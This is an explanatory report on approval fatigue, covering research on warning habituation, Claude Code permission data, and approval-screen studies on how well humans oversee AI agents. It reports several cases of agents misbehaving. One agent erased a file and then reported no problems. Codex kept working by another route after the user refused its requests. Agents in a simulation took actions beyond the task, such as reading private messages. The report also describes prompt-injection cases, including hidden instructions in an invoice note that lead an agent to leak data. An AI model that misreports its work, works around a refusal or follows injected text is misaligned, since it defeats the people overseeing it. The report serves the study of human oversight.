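| Explanation | After a rest | If the prompt changes its look | If harmful requests become more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Attention partly recovers | Attention recovers | Little change, unless harmful requests look different |
| Vigilance decrement | Detection recovers | Little lasting change | Detection improves |
| Fatigue from effort | Performance recovers | Little change | No improvement, since there is more work to do |
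| Learned trust | No recovery | Little change, unless the new look suggests a new risk | Attention recovers once the user notices the harm |

### Consent dialogs and browser warnings

In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent dialog, in 12 versions that varied its wording and appearance. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, which users must accept before they can install a program, the more likely people were to accept it blindly. Fewer people consented when the request was polite or when the buttons made clear that the choice was voluntary.

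The privacy tool's users had apparently carried over a response from other software. This could be habituation to a familiar look, or it could be a habit. Vance and colleagues distinguish the two. Habituation reduces attention, while a habit is an action that someone has learned to perform on a cue because it gets them what they want, such as clicking "accept" on a licence agreement to get a program installed.

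Browser warnings have been studied on a much larger scale. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to 25.4 million Firefox and Chrome warnings in ordinary use. Some warnings concerned sites that spread malicious software (malware) or impersonated other sites to steal passwords (phishing). Others, called SSL warnings, appeared when the browser couldn't verify a site's identity. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked through to reach the site.

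| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most people heeded the warning. Wang and colleagues write that users click through more than 90% of SSL warnings without reading them, but the click-through rate was well below that in both browsers. Laboratory studies of older browsers did find rates of 90% or more. In a later laboratory study, over 40% of participants said that being in a laboratory had influenced them to click through, for example because they felt safe there.

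The gap between the browsers suggests that design matters, though Akhawe and Felt could not isolate which part of the design was responsible. The number of clicks required probably wasn't, because people dismissed Chrome's malware warning more often than Firefox's even though Chrome's took two clicks and Firefox's took one. Part of the gap in SSL warnings is a measurement artefact. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. If someone leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times, the click-through rate is 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. After Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning, the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

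Chrome users also responded differently to different SSL errors:

| Error | Share of SSL warnings | Clicked through | About half of the clicks came within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised certificate issuer | 56% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Certificate for a different site name | 25% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired certificate | 18% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

People dismissed the most common certificate error, an unrecognised issuer, fastest and most often. Akhawe and Felt take this as a sign of warning fatigue, but learned trust explains it just as well. A site with an unrecognised issuer triggers the warning on every visit, so its regular users have seen it many times without coming to harm. An expired certificate usually appears on a site that worked normally before, so the warning may surprise its users.

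Other results fit learned trust better than habituation. In both browsers, people ignored SSL warnings far more often than malware and phishing warnings. Many SSL warnings came from badly configured but harmless sites, whereas malware and phishing warnings were almost always right. The warnings also differed in how they looked and in the danger they described, so this comparison is only suggestive. The weekly click-through rate for Chrome's malware warning ranged from 11% to 25%, although the warning's design stayed the same. Akhawe and Felt suspect that the rate rose when the list of dangerous sites included well-known ones that people trusted. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues likewise found that Chrome users consistently heeded malware warnings about sites they had not visited before.

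### Measuring habituation in the brain

A quick click can't show whether the user failed to notice a warning or noticed it and decided it was harmless. In *Users Aren't (Necessarily) Lazy* (2014), Anderson, Vance and colleagues therefore used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to track brain activity while people looked at repeated images. Activity in the visual processing areas fell sharply with repetition, and it fell more for security warnings than for images of ordinary software. They concluded that habituation results from how the brain works, not from laziness.

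Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) found a dramatic drop in visual processing after only the second exposure to a warning, according to the abstract of *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, which Schneier (2015) reproduces in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*. They also tested "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance. People habituated less to these than to ordinary warnings, both in the scanner and in an experiment that tracked mouse movements.

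Those experiments each took place in a single session. Vance and colleagues scanned each of 15 people at the same time of day for five days, and tracked their eyes. Each day they saw 20 warnings four times in the same form, and 20 others in four different forms: with a warning symbol, on a red background, with a jiggling animation and with a zoom. The researchers mixed in images of ordinary software, including 20 new ones a day. The new images helped separate habituation from fatigue, because a tired person should respond less to them too.

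Participants rested their eyes on an average of 9.1 places on an image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, the average fell by about 0.76 between the first and fourth showing of a warning. Overnight it recovered by 0.37, roughly half of that loss. With the changing warnings, the decline was about a third slower within a day and a fifth slower across days. Both kinds of warning appeared in random order in the same sessions, so general tiredness would not easily explain the difference.

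Participants also had to rate how serious each image was, and they did 99.8% of the time. They kept answering while looking less, so a log of their answers would not have shown the decline in attention. But someone who recognises a warning may need only a glance to respond correctly, so looking less isn't always a failure.

### Three weeks of permission requests

To find out whether people's decisions also got worse, Vance and colleagues ran a field experiment on students' own Android phones. Each weekday for three weeks, the students chose three apps to download and rank from an app store they believed was independent of the researchers. Before each download, a prompt listed the permissions the app wanted. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and had tested them on the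 list. Students who approved too many such apps risked losing course credit.

The students' catch rate, the share of forbidden apps they rejected, was 87% at the start. After three weeks it was 55% among students whose prompt always looked the same and 76% among those whose prompt varied in colour, layout or animation.

In the researchers' statistical model, each additional request lowered the odds of rejecting a forbidden app by about 2.7% with the unchanging prompt and 1.2% with the changing one. Students saw an average of 4.74 requests a day, or 71 in total. After 71 requests with the unchanging prompt, the probability of rejecting a forbidden app would fall from the model's starting point of 89% to about 54%.

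After a break of a day or more, people's odds of rejecting a forbidden app were about 2.2 times as high, enough to raise a catch rate from 55% to 73%. This estimate is shaky because it is statistically significant only if one assumes beforehand that a break can't make people worse at catching these apps. But it agrees with the partial recovery seen in the scanner.

Neither a vigilance decrement nor tiredness from the task plausibly explains most of the decline. The students received fewer than five prompts a day, at times they chose, so they did not have to stay alert for long or do much work. They may have grown bored with the study over three weeks, but boredom should have affected both groups.

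Learned trust is harder to rule out. No student suffered any harm from approving a forbidden app, so they may have concluded that the danger wasn't real. Vance and colleagues reply that the students with the changing prompt also suffered no harm, yet remained much more careful. That reply explains the 21-point difference between the groups well, but it doesn't explain the 11-point fall that occurred even with the changing prompt, some of which could be learned trust. A changing prompt might also have made the store seem less familiar and so reduced trust as well as habituation.

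The study doesn't report how often students rejected harmless apps. If those rejections also became rarer, students may have become more willing to approve anything, perhaps because rejecting an app meant choosing another. If students had stopped reading altogether, they would have rejected harmless and forbidden apps equally often. The analysis also left out 32 of the 134 students who signed up, because they stopped taking part too early.

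Vance and colleagues review other experiments with similar results. In one by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, people dismissed the same dialog many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its text changed. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to a third. In a study by Sunshine and colleagues, people remembered how they had answered earlier warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk was different, which looks like learned trust or habit.

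### The dispute over decision fatigue

People who say that reviewers get tired of deciding often cite a study of Israeli parole hearings, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011). It covered 1,112 rulings by eight judges, whose days had two meal breaks. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and nearly none by the end. After a break, the rate returned to about 65%. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions had worn the judges down, so that they fell back on the default of refusing.

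The order of the cases may also explain the pattern. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) found that the boards tried to finish one prison's cases before each break and usually heard prisoners without a lawyer last. Those prisoners won less often. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation.

Glöckner (2016) raised a separate problem. Granting a request took 7.4 minutes on average, and refusing one took 5.2. If judges avoid starting a case that looks long shortly before a break, the last cases in a session will mostly be short, and so mostly refusals. His simulations suggest that this could account for a substantial part of the decline in granted requests without any fatigue.

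The effect is also suspiciously large. A fall from 65% to 5% divides the odds of success by about 35, an effect of roughly two standard deviations. If a few hours of work changed people's decisions that much, it would be obvious in courtrooms and hospitals.

Large replications have also found little evidence for "ego depletion", the theory behind the fatigue explanation. The theory is that self-control and decisions draw on a limited mental resource. In 2010 Hagger and colleagues combined nearly 200 published tests and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations. When 23 laboratories repeated one such experiment with 2,141 people in 2016, the effect was 0.04, not distinguishable from zero. In 2021 Vohs and colleagues published a second project, with 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, that found an effect of 0.06.

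These replications remove the main reason to believe that a few dozen approvals would use up a person's capacity to decide, and the parole study is too ambiguous to provide another. But the replications mostly tested whether a few minutes of effort impair performance on the next task, so they don't show that a moderator decides as well in the eighth hour as in the first.

### What "fatigue" can mean in approval fatigue

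Habituation is the best supported of the four explanations for why people stop reading approval prompts. Measurements of brain activity and eye movements support it directly, and it correctly predicts that attention will partly recover after a rest and that a changing prompt will hold attention longer. But the evidence comes mostly from small groups or students, and it concerns security warnings rather than requests from AI agents.

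The next explanation, learned trust, probably matters more for agents than for the warnings in these experiments. A warning means that something may be wrong, but most of an agent's requests concern ordinary steps in a task the user has asked for, so approving them usually brings a useful result. The two explanations are also less clearly separate than the table suggests. *Habituation*, an article on how to measure the phenomenon, disputes the usual view that habituation involves no learned associations.

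The evidence for vigilance decrement and fatigue from effort comes from tasks other than approving requests. Mackworth's observers had to notice signals that came without an alert, whereas an approval prompt interrupts the user. Both explanations are more plausible when someone spends hours approving an agent's actions.

"Approval fatigue" is a reasonable name for declining attention to repeated requests, as long as it doesn't imply that the user is exhausted or that a break will solve the problem. Researchers have measured a fall in the catch rate within coding sessions, but that alone doesn't show the cause, because the prompts seen, time spent watching, work done and harmless requests received all increase together as a session goes on.

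## How people respond when AI agents ask for approval

The figures for coding sessions come from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic has tested how many dangerous commands people reject and published how often its users accept the agent's requests and how often they turn the requests off.

### Once, always or never

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. The agent can read the project's files without permission, but by default it has to ask before it changes a file or runs a command. It shows the programmer the proposed edit, waits for an answer, and then does the same for the command that reruns the test.

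When Claude Code asks for approval, the user can approve the action once or choose "Yes, don't ask again". According to Anthropic's user guide, *Configure permissions*, the second choice lasts until the session ends if the action is a file edit. If the action is a command, the choice becomes a saved rule that also covers later sessions in the same code repository. Anthropic says that Claude Code offers "Yes, don't ask again" only if the prompt can show everything the rule would allow.

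Users can also write such rules themselves, or switch to a mode called bypassPermissions, in which the agent acts without asking. Anthropic says that rules forbidding an action still apply in that mode. The agent can also present a plan for approval before it starts work.

Two other coding agents, GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex, also offer both one-off approvals and approvals that last for a session or longer, as Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of how programmers handle permission requests. Wang and colleagues point out that "always allow" options reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do unchecked.

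Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user has chosen another default. In auto mode, an AI classifier reviews commands instead of the user, blocks the risky ones and lets the rest run. Most of the figures below are about the older arrangement, in which the user approves each action.

### How often users accept

In early 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. If the two figures count the same thing, the rejection rate fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, or newer models may propose fewer bad commands. The user base also changed, doubling between January and mid-February 2026 alone, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent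 autonomy in practice* (2026).

Anthropic argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users approve by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 10% of the requests deserved rejection, users caught at most 30% of those, but if only 1% did, users could have caught all of them.

Only 0.8% of actions on Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents, appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic hasn't published the equivalent share for Claude Code's approval prompts, but it is presumably higher because the agent doesn't ask about harmless steps such as reading a file. Even so, a careful reviewer might well accept 97% of the prompts.

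Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than commands. That is plausible, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Someone may reject a safe plan because they would rather solve the problem another way, while few people have a preference between two harmless commands. Still, the figure shows that Claude Code's users, as a group, don't approve everything they are shown.

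### Requests that never appear

The acceptance rate covers only the prompts people saw. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that approved shell commands in advance. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Many of these rules are very broad. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any Python program, which could delete files or upload them to a stranger's server. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules like the Python one, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule effectively stopped reviewing commands. If they are shares of those who wrote a rule, about half of that group did, or 24% of active users.

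Rules like these should lower the acceptance rate, because they remove routine prompts that users would have accepted. If a user rejects 3 out of 100 prompts and a new rule removes 60 routine ones, the same 3 rejections come out of 40 prompts and the acceptance rate drops to 92.5%. The spread of broad rules therefore can't explain why acceptance rose to 97%.

Some users turn off some or all approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Those sessions have no review step to rubber-stamp. Anthropic calls bypassing prompts unsafe in most situations. It can be reasonable on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it, but there is no public figure for how many of these sessions ran on one.

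### What changes with experience

People who have used Claude Code for longer approve less by hand. Anthropic found that, among people who signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.) Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, a security newsletter article, likewise finds the data more nuanced than the claim that nobody reviews anything. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development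 but barely exist anywhere else*, however, observes that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

Whether oversight increases overall depends on how many rejections are lost when users turn off the prompts. Suppose each turn contains two prompts and a new user rejects 7% of them. That user rejects at least one action in about 14% of turns. If the user then turns off the prompts and interrupts four more turns in every hundred, total interventions fall. Anthropic doesn't report how many prompts a turn contains, so this is only an illustration.

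Most interruptions seem to be about getting the work done properly. Anthropic used its Claude model to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and the second (17%) was that Claude was slow, stuck or excessive. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the top five reasons, though these account for only about two-thirds of the total.

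Anthropic adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. New users also had to approve everything by hand by default, so some of the auto-approval trend may be people changing a setting they never wanted. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published the study in February 2026 must have averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been more willing than others to auto-approve from the start.

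On the public API, at least one person appeared to be involved in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so both figures are upper limits. People therefore seem to supervise individual steps least on the tasks where an error may be hardest to spot. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

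Makers of other agents don't seem to have published comparable acceptance rates. The closest equivalent is *AI Agent Autonomy*, by the software analytics company Jellyfish, which also covers Claude Code. It classes a turn as having low supervision if a person is active for no more than 30% of the time. Supervision was low in 9% of ordinary turns and 83% of the longest 0.1%. But Jellyfish counts a turn as over when the person steps in, so very long turns are almost by definition ones where nobody stepped in.

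### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands by planting one in each of 1,053 coding sessions. Professional testers, hired through a research vendor, worked in a test environment and knew about the evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved.

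The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 sessions, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the auto mode classifier, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
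|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The second column shows how useful a person would be as a backup for the classifier. Of the 116 commands the classifier missed, people caught 6, or about 5%. Adding the person would raise the number caught from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%).

If people's mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, people would have caught about 13.6% of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or 16 of them. They caught fewer, probably because some of the commands didn't look dangerous to anyone. Because the number they caught is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, which is only one in nine at the high end.

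The catch rate was 13.6%, but some or all of the testers who caught the dangerous command may have been rejecting prompts at random, without reading them. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected ordinary prompts. If they rejected 3% of them, as Claude Code's users do, they were about four and a half times as likely to reject a dangerous command as an ordinary one, so some of them must have been reading the prompts.

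Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed the same.

### Reasons to doubt the size of the effect

Anthropic published these results in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. At a conference the month before, Cat Wu of Anthropic had said that the main risks with auto mode were "far lower than the average human reviewer", as quoted by the developer Simon Willison. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands used in the test. If the people who chose them had the same idea of danger as the people who wrote the classifier's rules, the test would favour the classifier. In an earlier company test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases, compared with 11% here.

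The testers also had little reason to be careful, because they were working on somebody else's project in an environment built for the study and would have lost nothing if a folder was deleted. In the survey of programmers by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester who approved a destructive command may have noticed it and decided, correctly, that it could do no harm in the study environment.

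The students in the phone experiment by Vance and colleagues did far better than the testers, still rejecting 55% of forbidden apps after three weeks of unchanging prompts. But the students knew what to look for and had course credit at stake, while the testers weren't told what to look for and each saw only one dangerous command in a session. These differences probably explain some of the gap between 13.6% and 55%. Most programmers have no list of forbidden commands, like the testers, but do have something to lose, like the students.

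The fall from 17% to 5% may not be entirely due to fatigue either. Anthropic doesn't say how the researchers chose when to show the dangerous command or whether they randomized the timing. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may have been overrepresented among those who saw the command late. Suppose careful testers catch 25% of dangerous commands and quick ones catch 5%. If 60% of the testers who see the command early are careful, and none of those who see it late are, the catch rate falls from 17% to 5% without any change in anyone's attention. A better test would randomly assign each tester to see the command at, say, the 5th or 60th prompt.

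Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, using an AI model to grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users therefore let some serious harm through even when real data was at stake. The comparison between the modes is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, possibly according to the task. Flagged sessions are also unusual, so neither figure applies to ordinary work.

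No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment. The closest work is Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some left the decision to an automated reviewer and some wrote their own rules in advance. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, the self-written rules blocked the least overreach, and a person had explicitly approved most of the overreach that occurred. People often wrote rules telling the agent to ask them, so they still faced approval prompts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* collected 960 approval decisions from 80 volunteers, but to compare ways of presenting a request.

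Yan's result makes it more believable that people often approve actions they should refuse. It doesn't confirm the 13.6% figure, which comes from one set of commands, one group of testers and one company's product. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers rely on). Anthropic's comparison is with an average user clicking through prompts, and a careful reviewer would presumably do better.

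### Why programmers approve

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could select several statements:

| Statement | Share who selected it |
|---|---|
| Checks requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Checks unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
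| Reads requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims requests | 33.6% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Refuses blanket permission and prefers to be asked | 22.4% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |

The interviews suggest several causes for quick approval. One person worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests began to look alike, which could be habituation or learned trust. The same person said there were too many requests to review them all. Another complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds", which defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Someone who read and decided on each request found it exhausting, which suggests fatigue from effort.

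Deadlines had the same effect as quotas do in other jobs. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work planned to read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked. This isn't necessarily reckless, because testing can reveal that the code is wrong, and 52.3% of respondents said they check the agent's work after it finishes. But checking afterwards doesn't help if the agent has already published a password or wiped a database.

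Respondents' accounts of their own care are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's experiment. If 47.7% of the testers had read every prompt carefully and recognised a clearly dangerous command 80% of the time, the catch rate would have been at least 38%, nearly three times the actual rate. Salerno and colleagues note that the survey relies on self-reports and may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions. They suspect that it underestimates the share of people who have become less careful. The testers in Anthropic's experiment may have been less careful than they would be at work.

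The table also shows that programmers look harder at requests that seem risky or unexpected, and skim the rest. This saves a lot of time and works well when danger is easy to spot, but they can miss a harmful command that looks like part of the task. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent did something different from what they expected.

Repeated acceptance is therefore a poor guide to what users want. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against letting software infer from a hundred quick approvals that the user would approve the next request, because the user may have been tired or in a hurry when giving them.

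Even a rejection may not achieve what the user intended. The interviewee who found the prompts exhausting had refused several requests from Codex while fixing a bug. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, apparently by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that route complied with the refusal. Agents are built to look for alternatives when a user blocks a step, which is useful if the user objected only to that command. But if the user objected to the whole approach, the agent may still do what the user was trying to prevent, even though the log will record an override.

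## What the approval screen shows, and whether better information helps

A reviewer who reads every approval request carefully can still approve a harmful action if the request leaves out the facts that make it harmful. The screen may show a command without its effects, or the harm may depend on something the agent did several steps earlier.

### A command without its effects

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give the example of an agent that asks to run "cargo build", a routine command that turns source code into a working program. The project uses somebody else's package, which contains a malicious script. During the build, the script reads the secret key that the programmer uses to log in to other computers and changes the command-line settings. The approval prompt shows only the build command, as it would for a harmless project.

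Longer commands can be hard to read even when they are harmless. In one test, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. Codex asked for permission to run a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched for the result. The prompt also included an option to stop being asked about the editing command, which can change any file the user can change.

If a harmful command looks the same as a harmless one, paying attention doesn't help. The reviewer's sensitivity, d′, is zero for such commands, so the reviewer rejects both kinds at the same rate. Suppose 40% of harmful commands look harmless. A reviewer who approves all of these and catches 90% of the rest catches 54% of harmful commands overall.

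### What 290 reports of file damage show

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from software projects' bug trackers. Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, such as a wiped drive, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that hadn't yet caused known damage.

User review contributed to 105 of the reports, or 36%. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, a setting often called "YOLO mode". In 31, the user had received a prompt that didn't make the effect clear, and a few reports fall into both groups. A report could have several causes, and the agent's model and the program that runs its commands contributed more often than the user did.

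Missing prompts were about two and a half times as common as uninformative ones in these reports. A better prompt can't directly help people who have turned prompts off. Zhong and colleagues argue that the problems are connected, because people who get many prompts they can't interpret eventually stop wanting them. That is plausible, but the counts alone don't show it.

The reports also can't show how common rubber-stamping is. The classification has no category for a user who received a clear prompt and approved it without reading it, and people may be reluctant to post about a mistake like that. No one knows how many harmless approvals there were for each report, either.

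Reviewing the agent's work afterwards has a similar information problem. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. One agent erased a file and immediately reported that no problems had occurred. Of the reports that said whether the files could be recovered, 40% described a permanent loss, either partial or total.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that shows the user the effects of an agent's commands instead of the commands themselves. It lets the agent run a command but holds back the changes to the user's files, then lists what the command created, altered or deleted. The user decides at the end whether to keep the changes. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent reads a sensitive file. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents themselves noticed and reversed the damage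 in 8. In the other 3, the user could still reject the harmful changes, but the experiment didn't test whether real users would spot them.

### Harm that depends on earlier steps

Sometimes the proposed action is harmless on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". One supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the full invoice details into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. To see the problem, the user needs to know what the agent put in the file.

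The study compared four approval screens, using 80 volunteers who each made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Each volunteer used only one of the screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, plus the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
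| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to their combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

On the last screen in the invoice example, the reviewer reads that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. The screen doesn't include a judgment on whether this breaks the user's instruction. The reviewer can check the statement by opening the log entries it is based on.

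The catch rate rose from 45% with the plain prompt to about 76% with the linked screen. People also rejected more safe requests, so part of the improvement could have come from greater suspicion. But they were better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones with the linked screen. Applying the signal-detection model to the group totals gives a d′ of about 1.3 for the plain prompt and 1.8 for the linked screen.

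Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising them better may also have helped, but that is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, people who saw the linked screen approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than people who saw the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Where the harm depended on a chain of several steps, each group approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

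Only 20 people used each screen. They were unpaid and recruited through social media, and the researchers did not publish an analysis plan before collecting the data. The statements on the linked screen were also always correct, whereas the software that generates them missed 13 of 120 violations in a separate test. A reviewer who trusted a reassuring statement about a missed violation could do worse than someone reading the log.

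Better information also takes longer to read. At the median times, 100 requests would take 27 minutes with the plain prompt and 55 minutes with the linked screen. A programmer who already finds the plain prompt too slow may not accept the linked screen.

### Clear descriptions and rules set in advance

People also approve questionable actions that the screen describes clearly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each prompt stated in plain language what the assistant would do, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved.

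People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the task. A second group first chose a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 66.8% of the actions that went beyond the task.

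| Action beyond the task | Approved by people asked about everything | Approved by people whose rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. The user hadn't asked for a call to the airport, but many travellers would welcome one. Excluding the call, the overall approval rates fall to 32% and 61%, still a wide gap between the groups.

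The 66.8% covers only the actions that people's rules sent back to them. The most cautious people had often chosen "never", so the prompts went disproportionately to people more willing to approve. This can't explain the whole gap. Across all actions beyond the task, including those the rules blocked or allowed automatically, 60% went ahead in the group with rules, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything.

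The number of prompts doesn't explain it either, since people with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. They may have felt safer because they had already set limits, but the study didn't test this. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment. The result was similar among those recruited first, although only 16 of them had written rules.

A "never" rule would have stopped the assistant from reading private information without blocking anything useful, because no task that day required reading it. But people wrote their rules before they knew what the assistant would propose, and 23 of 35 chose "ask".

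### Why the catch rates don't carry over to real use

Harmful or unwanted requests were extremely common in both studies:

| Group | Requests seen per person | Share that were unsafe or beyond the task | Share of those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four approval screens | 12 | 50% | 45–76% |
| Simulated day, asked about everything | 18 | 39% | 60% |
| Simulated day, automated reviewer first | 10 | 70% | 54% |
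| Simulated day, own rules first | 10.9 | 52% | 33% |

Nobody has published the share of harmful requests in ordinary use of agents. Claude Code users rejected 7% of prompts by Anthropic's early 2026 figure and 3% by its August figure. Anthropic thinks most prompts are for safe, routine commands, so the share of harmful ones is probably far below any in the table. In Anthropic's experiment, where each session contained one planted command, the catch rate was 13.6%.

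The low-prevalence effect is one reason to expect reviewers to catch a smaller share of unsafe requests in real use. An ideal reviewer with a d′ of 1.8, the value for the linked screen, catches 82% of unsafe requests when half of all requests are unsafe, but only 5% when one in a hundred is. These figures assume that the reviewer considers approving an unsafe request and rejecting a safe one equally harmful. If approving an unsafe request is ten times as harmful, the 5% rises to 35%.

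Suppose instead that people kept rejecting requests at the rates in the study, even though only 10 in 1,000 were unsafe. With the plain prompt, they would stop 4.5 unsafe actions and about 83 safe ones. With the linked screen, they would stop 7.6 unsafe actions and 140 safe ones. Stopping three more unsafe actions would mean blocking about 58 more safe ones. This is worthwhile if an unsafe action does at least 19 times as much harm as a needless refusal, which is surely true of deleting a company's database but not of leaving a file slightly untidy.

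The participants also had little time to get used to the prompts, since a session with the four screens lasted about 20 minutes. The simulated day involved no real money or messages. People may take more care with their own bank account, which would raise the catch rate, but they may also stop reading after several weeks of harmless requests. The ranking of the four screens is more likely than the percentages to hold in real use, provided people still read the screens.

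### Explanations that make people agree

Some screens also show the software's reasons for its recommendation. A reviewer could use these to find a mistake, but a fluent explanation can make a wrong recommendation more convincing.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested this in a field experiment led from Harvard Business School, reported in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025). According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 non-expert screeners judged 48 entries in a health competition run by MIT Solve, which supports social projects. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written explanation. According to a UMass seminar announcement, the AI was GPT-4 and the screeners made 3,002 decisions in total.

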